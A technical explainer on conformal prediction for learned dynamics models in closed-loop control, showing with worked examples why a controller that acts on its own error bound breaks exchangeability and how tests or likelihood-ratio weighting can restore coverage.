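# Conformal prediction in closed-loop control: why feedback breaks exchangeability and what restores coverage

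## What does conformal prediction guarantee about a learned dynamics model?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictive model's errors on past data to compute a bound on its next error. The bound holds with a probability that the user chooses, such as 90 per cent. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, and control engineers now use it for robots, cars and drones whose behaviour they can model only approximately. They value it because it needs no assumption about how the model works or how its errors are distributed. It does require the new data to resemble the old, and a controller that acts on the bound can violate this requirement by steering the system into situations that the old data do not describe.

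### The model and its error

A dynamical system has a state x, such as a drone's position and velocity, and an input u, such as its motor thrust. The true dynamics f give the rate at which the state changes, ẋ = f(x, u). Engineers rarely know f, so they use a learned model f̂, often a neural network or polynomial fitted to recorded motion. The model error is ε(x, u) = f(x, u) − f̂(x, u).

A policy π chooses the input from the current state, u = π(x). Running the policy on the real system for a time T produces a closed-loop trajectory, so called because each input depends on the state that earlier inputs produced. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) treats the dynamics as deterministic, so only the starting state is random. The error function ε depends only on the system and the model, but the policy affects which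 states a trajectory visits and therefore which values of ε occur along it.

Classical robust control requires a bound on the size of ε over every state and input. For a learned model, this bound is usually unknown, and an engineer's guess may be too low. Conformal prediction instead provides a bound that holds along most runs.

### From past errors to a bound

The usual version is split conformal prediction. The engineer divides the data before training. The model learns from one part, and the other part, the calibration data, serves only to measure its errors. (On its own training data the model would look better than it is.) Each of the n calibration items receives a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse the model predicted that item. The engineer then chooses a tolerated failure rate α, sorts the scores, and takes as the bound the k-th smallest, where

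k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up.

With nine scores and α = 0.1, k = 9 and the bound is the largest of the nine. A tenth score exceeds the bound only if it is the largest of all ten. If the tenth score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, that happens one time in ten.

The general proof requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are the usual case. If we rank the new score s among the n calibration scores, exchangeability makes each of its n + 1 possible ranks equally likely. If s has rank k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score is at least as large as s. The bound therefore holds with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise the probability that the bound holds.

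The argument uses exchangeability only to establish that every rank is equally likely, and the rest is counting. It does not depend on the quality of f̂. A poor model has large scores and therefore a large bound, which is just as valid as a good model's small bound but much less useful.

The bound is also not much larger than necessary. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), notes that when the scores have a continuous distribution, the coverage (the probability that a new score falls within the bound) is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The survey also gives the minimum number of calibration items for a finite bound, n ≥ (1 − α)/α, which is 9 for 90 per cent coverage and 99 for 99 per cent. With fewer items, k exceeds n, so there is no k-th score and the bound is infinite by convention.

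### Why a whole trajectory counts as one item

The thousands of time steps in a single drone flight are not exchangeable. The state at one moment largely determines the state at the next, so large errors tend to follow large errors, and shuffling the steps would change their joint distribution. Whole trajectories are exchangeable if they start from independently drawn states and run under the same policy, so n is the number of trajectories rather than the number of time steps.

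Each trajectory then needs one score. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, use the largest model error along the way:

s = sup ‖ε(x(t), u(t))‖ over all t from 0 to T.

If s ≤ r, the model error stayed within r at every moment of the run. This is the right bound for safety, since a single collision makes a run unsafe. Computing the score requires the true rate of change of the state along each calibration run, and Hsu and Tsukamoto assume that these data are free of noise. If sensors record only at intervals Δt, the largest error may fall between two readings. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues account for this by adding LΔt to the largest recorded error, where L is a limit on how fast the error can change.

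The alternative is to compute a separate bound for each time step and add up the chances of failure. The controller in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) does this, and the paper's conclusion notes that adding them up may make the method too cautious. Lindemann and colleagues measured this effect on simulated pedestrians, using a neural network to predict their positions 20 steps ahead. They aimed for 95 per cent coverage, used 596 calibration trajectories and repeated the experiment 500 times. On average, the step-by-step bounds covered 99.4 per cent of new trajectories, while bounds from the single score covered 94.6 per cent.

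The step-by-step method is conservative because it spreads the failure rate of 0.05 over 20 steps, leaving 0.0025 for each. With 596 calibration trajectories, ⌈0.9975 × 597⌉ is 596, so the bound at each step is the largest calibration error at that step. With a single score per trajectory, the bound is the 568th smallest score. The step-by-step method also needs at least 399 trajectories to give finite bounds, while the single score needs only 19.

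Prediction errors are larger further ahead, so with a plain maximum over the steps, the last steps would set the bound for all of them. Lindemann and colleagues correct for this by weighting the steps, with weights from a separate set of 50 trajectories.

### What the 90 per cent refers to

The guarantee so far is marginal, meaning that the probability is over both the calibration data and the new trajectory. Checking it requires many repetitions, each with new calibration data, a new bound and a new test. Lindemann and colleagues did this for a robot that uses noisy sensors to locate two places. With a target of 95 per cent, coverage over 500 repetitions was 96.3, 94.7 and 95.7 per cent for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000. Larger calibration sets make coverage vary less from one set to another, but they do not raise its average.

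That spread matters because an engineer usually has one calibration set. Once that set is collected, the bound is fixed, and its actual coverage may be above or below the target. If the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With n = 200 and α = 0.1, k is ⌈0.9 × 201⌉ = 181, and the distribution has a mean of 0.9005 and a standard deviation of about 0.021. So about 47 per cent of calibration sets produce a bound that covers less than 90 per cent of new runs, though seldom less than 86 per cent.

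A calibration-conditional guarantee deals with the unlucky sets. It holds that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, the bound they produce has coverage of at least 1 − α. It requires independent scores; exchangeability alone is not enough. The price is a stricter failure rate,

ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

and the bound becomes the score of rank ⌈(1 − ᾱ)n⌉. The correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability.

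Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use n = 200 and α = δ = 0.1 for an inverted pendulum, a standard test problem in control. The square root is then √(2.303/400) ≈ 0.076, ᾱ is about 0.024, and 0.976 × 200 rounds up to 196. The controller must therefore guard against the 196th score instead of the 181st. (The survey by Lindemann and colleagues adds an infinite score to the list before taking the quantile, which moves the rank to 197.)

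Only four of the 200 calibration scores are larger than that. If a few trajectories have much larger errors than the rest, the 196th score can be much larger than the 181st. The formula is also far stricter than necessary. Lindemann and colleagues mention a sharper variant based on the Beta distribution, which with these numbers requires only the 186th score.

| Score used as the bound (n = 200) | Average coverage | Chance that a calibration set gives less than 90% coverage |
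|---|---|---|
| 181st (marginal rule) | 90.0% | 47% |
| 186th (from the Beta distribution) | 92.5% | 9% |
| 196th (from Hoeffding's inequality) | 97.5% | under 0.001% |

The Hoeffding formula needs at least 116 trajectories before ᾱ is even positive, where the marginal rule manages with nine.

Both kinds of guarantee average over starting states. The 10 per cent of runs that break the bound may all begin in the same region of the state space, and a drone that always takes off from that region could break the bound on every flight. Lindemann and colleagues point out that coverage for every individual input is impossible without further assumptions.

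### How a controller uses the bound

A controller can incorporate the bound through a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For example, h could be the squared distance to an obstacle minus the square of a safety radius. If the controller ensures that ḣ ≥ −γh for some γ > 0, h may shrink towards zero but cannot pass it.

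The controller can compute ḣ only through the model. The true value is ⟨∇h, f̂⟩ + ⟨∇h, ε⟩, and in the worst case an error of size r points straight at the obstacle and lowers it by ‖∇h‖r. The robust condition holds that amount in reserve:

⟨∇h(x), f̂(x, u)⟩ + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r.

As long as the model error stays within the margin r, the true system satisfies ḣ ≥ −γh. This implies h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt) h(x(0)), so the system stays safe if it starts safe.

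Suppose a robot's modelled velocity equals its input (f̂ = u), and it is one metre from the centre of an obstacle with a safety radius of half a metre. Then h = 0.75 and ‖∇h‖ = 2. With γ = 4, the condition limits its approach speed to 1.5 − r metres per second, so a margin of r = 0.5 lowers the limit from 1.5 to 1. On the edge of the safety zone, where h = 0, the robot has to command a retreat speed of at least r, in case the true motion carries it inwards.

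The controller starts from a nominal input u_nom(x), chosen for the task, and finds the nearest input that meets the condition by minimising ½‖u − u_nom(x)‖² subject to the inequality above. If the model is linear in u apart from a constant term, the inequality is too, and the problem is a quadratic program that a computer can solve at every control step. The margin changes the robot's behaviour only where the nominal input would violate the condition.

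Stability has a matching condition. A control Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from the state where it should settle, and the controller enforces

⟨∇V(x), f̂(x, u)⟩ + cV(x) ≤ −‖∇V(x)‖ r,

which makes V decay at least as fast as e^(−ct) while the error stays within r.

Both conditions assume that every state has a permitted input that satisfies them, but such an input may not exist if the margin is large or the motors are weak. Hsu and Tsukamoto therefore allow for functions that violate the conditions in some states. They use a second calibration set to bound the violation, and its failure probability adds to that of the first. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because V decays only up to a residual term and safety follows only if the corresponding term for h is small enough.

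A model predictive controller plans a sequence of inputs over some horizon, applies the first one and plans again. It uses the bound to tighten its constraints, so that it plans against a stricter limit than the real one. For example, the sensor robot of Lindemann and colleagues has to come within 0.6 of each true location. If the sensor error is at most C with 95 per cent probability, a path planned to come within 0.6 − C of the measured locations suffices.

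Keeping clear of pedestrians works the same way. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) write the required separation at time t as b_t. If the pedestrians do not react to the vehicle, the planner has to keep it at least b_t + q from their predicted positions, where q is the conformal bound on the prediction error. Lindemann and colleagues show that a bound on one-step-ahead predictions is enough when the vehicle replans at every step, because the controller carries out only the first step of each plan. Their proof assumes that the planner always finds a solution and that the pedestrians' paths are independent of the vehicle's.

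### Coverage is not the same as safety

For a policy fixed in advance, these pieces together give a safety guarantee, which Hsu and Tsukamoto proved first and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues restate. If the calibration trajectories and the new one come from the same policy, that policy satisfies the barrier condition with the conformal bound as its margin, and every run starts in the safe set, then the system stays in the safe set up to time T with probability at least 1 − α. The proof uses the fact that every run whose score is within the margin is safe, so the probability of safety is at least the probability of coverage.

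A run can be safe even when the model error exceeds r, because the error may point away from the obstacle or occur in open space where the barrier condition has plenty of slack. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues ran a simulated robot through a maze of 17 round obstacles with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Under two simple rules for setting the margin, the score stayed within the margin in only 66.8 and 87.2 per cent of test runs, but every run was safe. A record without collisions is therefore poor evidence that an error bound is valid. When coverage fails, the proof of safety no longer holds, but collisions may or may not follow.

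The fixed-policy assumption in that guarantee is hard to satisfy, because the controller needs its margin before it can run, but the margin is supposed to come from data on its runs.

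## Why does a controller that acts on the error bound invalidate it?

The margin is computed from data that themselves depend on the margin. A margin r determines the policy π_r, because r appears in the constraint the controller must satisfy. The policy determines which states and inputs occur during a run, and therefore the run's score, and a quantile of the scores becomes the new margin. If the engineer then puts this margin into the controller, the policy changes, and the scores used to compute the margin came from a controller that is no longer running.

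Engineers usually enter this circle by calibrating with some other controller, often one with no margin at all. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, do this for a robot that plans its path among other moving agents. They record the first calibration data with a margin of zero, compute a margin q and then run the planner with q. The other agents respond to the new behaviour, which produces what Binny and Dixit call an endogenous distribution shift. They describe one turn of the circle as a map between distributions of trajectories:

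D_next = F(CP(D)).

CP maps a distribution to a conformal threshold, and F maps a threshold to the distribution that results when the controller uses it. If the threshold is calibrated on D, the conformal guarantee applies to D, but the robot operates under F(CP(D)). The two distributions match only if D is a fixed point of F∘CP.

The same gap appears in power grids. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (Taghieh and Park, 2026) presents a controller that keeps generators within a frequency band after a fault. Taghieh and Park calibrate the controller's margin on simulated runs with the margin set to zero, then deploy the controller with the margin switched on. Their coverage guarantee assumes that a new fault scenario is exchangeable with the calibration scenarios, and switching the margin on can break this assumption.

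A coverage figure therefore means little unless the controller is specified. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) defines calibration relative to the closed-loop distribution of a stated controller, which may be a baseline, an earlier version or the one the engineer wants to certify.

### What the conformal robustness theorem assumes

Hsu and Tsukamoto call their method conformal robustness. Their own version of the safety guarantee covers any locally Lipschitz policy (one whose input never changes infinitely steeply with the state) that satisfies the barrier condition with the conformal quantile Q as its margin. It is not stated for a fixed policy. A parallel theorem covers stability.

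The only statistical assumption is that the new run's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores. Hsu and Tsukamoto posit this and add that the runs need not all use the same control input. In principle, an engineer could pick the controller for each calibration run and for deployment at random from the same pool, and the n + 1 scores would be exchangeable. But the theorem is about a controller whose margin is Q, and Q cannot be computed until the last calibration run is over. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues conclude that in practice the assumption can hold only for a policy fixed in advance. They also point out that fixing the policy defeats the goal of building a controller from the margin.

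Hsu and Tsukamoto's second calibration set, which they use to bound how far the controller violates the condition, does not have this problem. They collect it under the policy that already contains the first margin, so it describes the controller that will run, unlike the data used to set that margin.

In simulations of four standard problems, they compared controllers with and without the margin. For example, a margin of 0.196 kept an inverted pendulum stable for five seconds from 30 random starting states, while the controller without a margin failed to do so. This is good evidence that a margin helps, but it does not test coverage. A coverage test would require counting how often the deployed controller's scores stayed within 0.196.

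### An example in which coverage and safety fall to zero

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional system for which every step can be worked out by hand. The state x is a single number and the safe set is x ≥ 0, so h(x) = x. The model is f̂ = u and its error is ε = −(2 + x)u. The true dynamics are therefore

ẋ = u − (2 + x)u = −(1 + x)u.

For any x above −1, the system moves in the opposite direction from the model's prediction. A positive input pulls the state towards the edge at zero, although the model predicts that it will push the state away. Starting states are uniform between 0 and 1, each run lasts T = 2, and α = 0.1.

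**Calibration.** The calibration policy applies the constant input u = −0.3. The true system then follows ẋ = 0.3(1 + x), with the solution

x(t) = (1 + x₀)e^(0.3t) − 1.

The state only grows, so every run is safe. The size of the error is 0.3(2 + x), which is largest at the end of the run, when t = 2:

s = 0.3(2 + x(2)) = 0.3(1 + (1 + x₀)e^0.6).

Since e^0.6 ≈ 1.822, the score rises in a straight line from 0.85 for x₀ = 0 to 1.39 for x₀ = 1. The starting states are uniform, so the scores are too, and their 90 per cent quantile is the score at x₀ = 0.9:

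r = 0.3(1 + 1.9 × 1.822) ≈ 1.34.

This is the exact quantile, which a conformal bound would approach with unlimited calibration data.

**Deployment.** The engineer now builds the controller from the earlier quadratic program, with −0.3 as the nominal input, γ = 0.5 and the margin r. The gradient of h is 1, so the constraint is u + 0.5x ≥ r, and the permitted input nearest to −0.3 is max{−0.3, r − 0.5x}. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the second term is always the larger, so the new policy is

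u = r − 0.5x,

which lies between 0.84 and 1.34. The margin has reversed the sign of the input and made it up to four and a half times as large.

At the first instant of a run the error is (2 + x₀)(r − 0.5x₀). The first factor is at least 2 and the second at least 0.84, so the deployed score is at least 1.68 from every starting state. The margin is 1.34. Coverage has fallen from 90 per cent to zero before the system has moved. (The figure of 1.68 is only a convenient lower bound. Maximising the error over the whole run puts every deployed score between 2.68 and 2.73, about twice the margin.)

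The controller also fails to keep the system safe. The true velocity is −(1 + x)(r − 0.5x), which is below −0.84 while x is between 0 and 1, so every run crosses zero within 1/0.84 ≈ 1.19 time units, before T = 2. The exact solution shows that even a run from x₀ = 1 leaves the safe set after 0.63 time units.

| | Calibration policy | Deployed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.3 | 1.34 − 0.5x |
| True velocity | 0.3(1 + x) | −(1 + x)(1.34 − 0.5x) |
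| Scores | 0.85 to 1.39 | 2.68 to 2.73 |
| Runs with a score within 1.34 | 90% | 0% |
| Runs that stay safe | 100% | 0% |

The margin r itself causes the failures. With r = 0 the policy would be max{−0.3, −0.5x}, which is never positive in the safe set, so the state would never fall and every run would be safe. At x = 0, the edge of the safe set, the constraint requires an input of at least r. The error there is twice the input, so any positive margin r leads to an error of at least 2r, which is more than the margin covers.

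The model in the example gets the direction of motion wrong, which is an extreme case, and the bound can hold when the error is smaller. Suppose the error is −cu for some constant c, so that ẋ = (1 − c)u. Calibration with u = −0.3 gives every run a score of 0.3c, so the margin is r = 0.3c. If c is less than 1, the system moves the right way but more slowly than the model predicts. The margin is then below 0.3, the deployed input never exceeds 0.3 in size, and the error never exceeds 0.3c. The bound still holds even though the policy and the distribution of states have both changed, which shows that exchangeability, though sufficient for coverage, is not necessary. If c is greater than 1, the input at the edge is r and the error is cr, which exceeds the margin, so the bound fails there. In this system, whether the bound holds depends on whether the error at the edge grows faster than the margin.

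Results vary among less contrived systems. In the simulations of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a margin calibrated once and then kept fixed worked well for the inverted pendulum, but the same procedure produced the 66.8 per cent coverage in the maze.

### Three ways to lose exchangeability

In the worked example, the change of policy alone invalidates the guarantee. The margin there is an exact quantile, a constant that does not depend on the calibration sample, so the new run is independent of the calibration runs but comes from a different distribution.

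In practice, the margin is computed from a finite set of calibration scores. It then determines the policy, which influences the new score, so the new score also depends on the calibration scores. This dependence can reduce coverage even if the new score, averaged over all possible calibration sets, has exactly the same distribution as the old ones. Suppose there are nine independent calibration scores, uniform between 0 and 1, and α = 0.1, so that the margin r is the largest of the nine. Suppose also that a smaller margin makes the controller bolder and its error larger, so that the new score is s = 1 − r⁹. Since r⁹ is uniform between 0 and 1, s is too, like each calibration score. But s is within the margin only if r + r⁹ ≥ 1, which means r ≥ 0.824. This holds for 82.4 per cent of calibration sets, below the 90 per cent target, because the largest errors occur when the margin is smallest.

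The time steps of one run are also dependent, which is a separate problem that would exist even if the policy never changed. Scoring each run as a single item deals with this dependence, as Taghieh and Park do when they give each simulated fault scenario one score. But it does not solve the other two problems, so n independent runs under the calibration policy can still give the wrong bound for the deployed policy.

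### Covariate shift and feedback covariate shift

Statisticians split each data point into an input X, also called the covariate, and an outcome Y. In a control system, X can be the current state and control input, and Y the next state.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the input X changes, but the conditional distribution of the outcome, P(Y | X), stays the same. The calibration inputs come from a distribution P_X, and the new input comes from a different distribution P̃_X. The new point is independent of the calibration data.

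Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, dropped the independence. Their motivating case is a protein engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to propose a new one that should perform better. The proposal depends on the measurements, but the new protein's actual performance is a fact of nature that does not depend on how the engineer arrived at it. They call this feedback covariate shift and define it in three steps:

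1. Draw the data points Z₁, …, Z_n independently, each with X_i from P_X and Y_i from P(Y | X_i).
2. Let these data determine a new input distribution, P̃_(X; Z₁…Z_n).
3. Draw the new input from this distribution and its outcome from the unchanged P(Y | X).

The rule in step 2 can be arbitrarily complicated and need not be smooth, but it must not depend on the order of the data. A controller that uses a conformal quantile meets this condition because the quantile depends only on the sorted scores, but one tuned mainly to the latest calibration runs violates it. The definition covers only one step of feedback. If the engineer updates the controller repeatedly, later calibration data depend on earlier data, and step 1 no longer describes them.

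Whether a controller causes covariate shift depends on how X is defined. Each data point must still be a whole run. Suppose X is the starting state and Y is the score. In the worked example, the starting states are uniform both times, but the score of a run from x₀ = 0 rises from 0.85 to 2.68. The distribution of Y given X has changed, so this is not covariate shift. The example does count as covariate shift if X is the full sequence of states and inputs, because a fixed formula then gives the score from X and only the distribution of X changes.

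The second description is the useful one, because it lets an engineer correct for the shift by giving more weight to the calibration runs that resemble deployment. The worked example has no such runs, since every calibration run used an input of −0.3 and the deployed inputs all lie above 0.8.

### When the outcome itself depends on the policy

If x contains everything that influences the next state, the probability density of a run under policy π is

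p_π(run) = μ(x₀) × ∏ π(u_t | x_t) P(x_(t+1) | x_t, u_t),

where μ is the distribution of starting states and the product runs over the time steps. A new policy changes the factors π(u_t | x_t) and nothing else. The physics, P(x_(t+1) | x_t, u_t), stays the same, and the shift is covariate shift.

This breaks down if something that matters is missing from x. Suppose that a drone's state consists of its position and velocity, and that its motors lose thrust when they are hot. Write z for the unrecorded temperature. Then

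P_π(x_(t+1) | x_t, u_t) = Σ_z P(x_(t+1) | x_t, u_t, z) P_π(z | x_t, u_t).

The first factor in the sum is determined by physics, but the second depends on how hard the policy has been driving the motors. Suppose the model error is 0.1 with cool motors and 0.5 with hot ones, and that at a given state and input the motors are hot 5 per cent of the time under a gentle controller and 30 per cent under an aggressive one. An error bound of 0.1 then covers 95 per cent of cases for the gentle controller but only 70 per cent for the aggressive one. Reweighting the recorded states and inputs cannot correct this, because they are identical for both controllers.

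Recent history can partly make up for a missing variable, since hot motors will have affected the last few seconds of flight. Taghieh and Park prove that their prediction error has one part from past disturbances and another from future ones, and that a window of recent measurements carries information about the first part. They therefore let the margin vary with the window. A power line that fails during the run is a different problem, because it changes the physics for every policy and has nothing to do with feedback.

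The car's policy can also affect how other people and vehicles move. In their 2025 work on interactive planning, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write a pedestrian's next state as f_Y(y, x, u, ν), where y is the pedestrian's current state, x and u are the car's state and input, and ν is random noise representing the pedestrian's intentions. If the engineer records only y, the distribution of the next y changes whenever the car's policy does. If the engineer records y, x and u, the distribution of the next y given all three may stay the same. The pedestrian still reacts to the car, but by the same rule, so the problem is covariate shift in a larger state. This requires the noise to be independent from step to step and the rule to stay fixed. The first condition fails if a pedestrian decided to cross several seconds ago, because that decision is a hidden state, and the second fails if pedestrians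 learn over months that the cars always yield.

The 2025 simulation shows how far coverage can fall. The pedestrian walks at a speed of 0.5 and also moves away from the car at a speed of 1/(d² + 1), where d is the distance between them. This added speed is 0.2 at a distance of 2 and 0.5 at a distance of 1. The predictor omits this reaction by design. While the car is far away, the pedestrian stays close to the predicted path, so the prediction errors are small. A small error bound then lets the car come closer, and the errors grow. Two methods that calibrated once and kept the result used a bound of about 0.54, and their coverage fell to nearly zero against a target of 90 per cent. A bound that did hold settled at about 0.78.

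Here a larger margin leads to smaller errors, the opposite of the worked example. Calibrating with a very cautious controller is therefore not a safe choice. Prediction errors are smallest when pedestrians react to a cautious controller, so the resulting bound can be too small for a less cautious one. The strength of the effect depends on who reacts. In the same work, five simulated quadcopters trained to avoid collisions with everyone around them changed their behaviour so little that coverage did not collapse.

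This circular dependence also arises in teams of robots. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating the error bounds can change the errors seen in later runs.

### When feedback does no harm

**The controller stays as it was during calibration.** An engineer can choose a margin r by judgement, then test it by running π_r and computing the conformal quantile q from those runs. If q ≤ r, the margin covers the errors of the controller that produced the data, and the safety guarantee applies to that controller without any update. With the calibration-conditional version of the bound, a margin whose true coverage is below 1 − α passes with probability at most δ. In the worked example, the test would reject r = 1.34 because the runs under that margin have scores of 2.68 or more. A failed test does not show which margin would pass, and an engineer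 who tries ten margins has to divide δ among the ten attempts.

The controller also counts as unchanged if the margin never alters the input. If the nominal input already satisfies the tightened constraint in every state the calibration runs visited, adding the margin would not have changed those runs.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* assumes that the controlled vehicle's inputs do not change the distribution of the other agents' paths. The prediction error then depends only on those paths, not on how the planner uses the bound. The paper suggests that this assumption holds approximately for a self-driving car that drives conservatively enough not to change how pedestrians behave. But a bound that permits more assertive driving may make the assumption false. The assumption also covers only errors in predicting other agents, so errors in the model of the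 car's own motion still depend on where and how it drives.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) prove that any continuous policy that satisfies the barrier condition with margin r keeps the system safe if the safe set is bounded and ‖ε(x, u)‖ ≤ r for every state in the region and every permitted input. The result involves no probability or calibration distribution, so the engineer can change the controller as often as necessary.

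Taghieh and Park point out that a bound valid for every operating condition is often so wide that no input can satisfy the tightened constraint. Such a bound is also hard to find. They derived worst-case bounds for their grid from errors measured on the intact network, but a fault or line outage can push the errors outside the measured range just when the margin matters most.

In the worked example, a region-wide bound would have been useless as a margin, but it would have shown the engineer at the design stage that this model cannot support a safe controller. Suppose that the input cannot exceed some size U. At x = 0 the error can reach 2U, so r would have to be at least 2U. The constraint there requires an input of at least r, which no permitted input satisfies. The bound of 1.34 from the calibration runs did not reveal this problem.

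## When do likelihood-ratio weights restore coverage for a new controller?

Old calibration runs can still give a valid bound for a new controller if each run is weighted in proportion to how much more likely the new controller would have been to produce it than the old one. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) proved this for prediction problems in general in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, and the method is called weighted conformal prediction. It is useful for control because it can bound the errors of a controller that has never run.

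The new controller must not depend on the calibration data, a condition that *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) makes explicit for standard covariate shift. An engineer can meet it with the margin test described earlier, by choosing r₀ without using the calibration data and deploying the controller only if the conformal bound q is at most r₀. With weights, the test needs no runs under the new controller. The probability that the controller passes and then makes an error larger than r₀ is at most α, because such an error would also exceed q. Using q as the margin would violate the condition, because the controller would then depend on the calibration data.

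### The weighted quantile

Let p be the probability density of a data point under the calibration policy and p̃ its density under the deployed policy. The likelihood ratio is w = p̃/p. Suppose we see all n + 1 data points, the n calibration points and the new one, but do not know which is new. If the new one is z_i, the joint density is p̃(z_i) times the product of p over the other points. This equals w(z_i) times the product of p over all n + 1 points, and that product is the same whichever point is new. The probability that z_i is the new point is therefore

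w(z_i) / (w(z₁) + … + w(z_(n+1))).

Without a shift, every weight is 1 and every point has probability 1/(n + 1), as in the ordinary proof. With a shift, the new score is a draw from the n + 1 scores with unequal probabilities, so it is at most the 1 − α quantile of this weighted distribution with probability at least 1 − α. The new score is unknown, so the method replaces it with infinity. This can raise the quantile, but it does not change whether the new score is at or below it.

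To compute the bound, the engineer sorts the calibration scores and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest score. The bound is the score at which the running total reaches 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the new point's weight. If the calibration weights sum to less than that, the bound is infinite.

In an example with α = 0.2, the nine calibration scores are 1 to 9. Scores 1 to 6 each have weight 1. Scores 7, 8 and 9 each have weight 3, because the new controller is more likely to produce the kind of run they came from. The running total of the weights is 6 at score 6, 9 at score 7, 12 at score 8 and 15 at score 9.

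| Weight of the new run | Total weight | 80% of the total | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (and all other weights 1) | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 17 | 13.6 | 9 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | infinite |

The bound becomes infinite once the new run's weight exceeds 3.75. The calibration data hardly represent a run with such a large weight.

The guarantee is that coverage is at least 1 − α marginally, that is, on average over the calibration data and the new run. It requires the exact likelihood ratio up to a constant factor, which cancels. It also requires overlap, meaning that anything that can happen under the deployed policy could also have happened under the calibration policy. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that coverage has no useful upper bound without further conditions on the weights, because a single point can have much of the total weight.

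They tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, resampling the test data to favour certain conditions. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, with a target of 90 per cent, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2 per cent of the resampled points and the weighted version 90.8 per cent. Coverage varied more from split to split than it had without the shift. The cause was a smaller effective sample size,

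n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which estimates how many equally weighted points the weighted ones are worth. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only n_eff calibration points, coverage varied by almost the same amount. In the example with nine scores, n_eff is 15²/33, or about 6.8.

### Unknown dynamics cancel from the ratio

For a controller, each data point is a whole run. A change of policy alters only the action probabilities in the run's density, so everything else cancels:

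w(run) = ∏ π_new(u_t | x_t) / π_cal(u_t | x_t).

An engineer who wrote both controllers can compute this product without knowing the dynamics. Suppose the calibration controller steers left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the new one steers left with probability 0.8. A run that goes left, left, right has weight 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4 = 1.024.

The cancellation also handles some hidden variables. In the earlier example of a drone whose motors lose thrust when hot, the temperature is part of the physics, which cancels even if nobody records the temperature. This requires that the motors' starting temperatures come from the same distribution under both policies, and that neither policy responds to the temperature except through the recorded state.

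The controller needs its margin at the start of a run, but the bound depends on the new run's weight, which is a product over actions the controller has not yet taken. If the ratio can never exceed some number B, the engineer can use B as the new run's weight. The guarantee still holds because a larger weight can only raise the bound. For α = 0.1, the bound is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least 9B, and since they average 1, this takes about 9B runs. In the steering example, B is 1.6ᵀ for a run of T steps, so the engineer needs about 990 runs for 10 steps and 109,000 for 20.

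### Why long runs use up the data

Suppose both policies add Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation to their inputs, and their mean inputs differ by 0.3 standard deviations in every state. Someone guessing which policy produced a single input would be right only 56 per cent of the time, but evidence accumulates over a run, and after 50 steps they would be right 86 per cent of the time. The weights are likelihood ratios based on the same evidence, so they spread out as runs get longer.

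If the means differ by δ standard deviations, the average of the squared ratio is e^(δ²) for one step and e^(Tδ²) for T steps. With many runs, the effective sample size approaches n divided by this average. For δ = 0.3 and T = 50, the average is e^4.5 ≈ 90, so 1,000 runs give an effective sample size of about 11.

| Steps per run | What 1,000 runs are worth (δ = 0.3) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 407 |
| 25 | 105 |
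| 50 | 11 |
| 100 | less than 1 |

The ratio of two such Gaussian densities has no upper limit, so the engineer has no B from which to compute a margin in advance. Even if the engineer computed each run's bound after the run ended, about one deployed run in eight would have a weight large enough to make the bound infinite. These runs count as covered, so the guarantee still holds, but a controller cannot use an infinite margin.

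Weighting works much better for small changes to a controller. If the means differ by 0.1 standard deviations instead of 0.3, 1,000 runs of 50 steps still have an effective sample size of about 607.

### Why deterministic controllers usually have no usable ratio

Most safety controllers, including the quadratic program described earlier, always apply the same input in the same state. If the old controller applies −0.3 in some state and the new one applies 1.2, the new one could not have produced any old run that passes through that state, so those runs have weight zero. In the one-dimensional example where coverage fell to zero, every calibration run has weight zero, so the weighted bound is infinite. An infinite bound is useless as a margin, but it does hold, unlike the unweighted bound of 1.34.

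To create overlap, both controllers need input noise, or the inputs must come from a finite set. Adding Gaussian noise only to the calibration inputs is not enough, because a deterministic new controller chooses one exact input, which has probability zero under any continuous distribution. Random disturbances to the motion do not create overlap either, because the controller can still be identified from the recorded inputs. Adding noise to the inputs also reduces safety. In the one-dimensional example, overlap would have required calibration runs with inputs above 0.8, which push the state towards the edge of the safe set.

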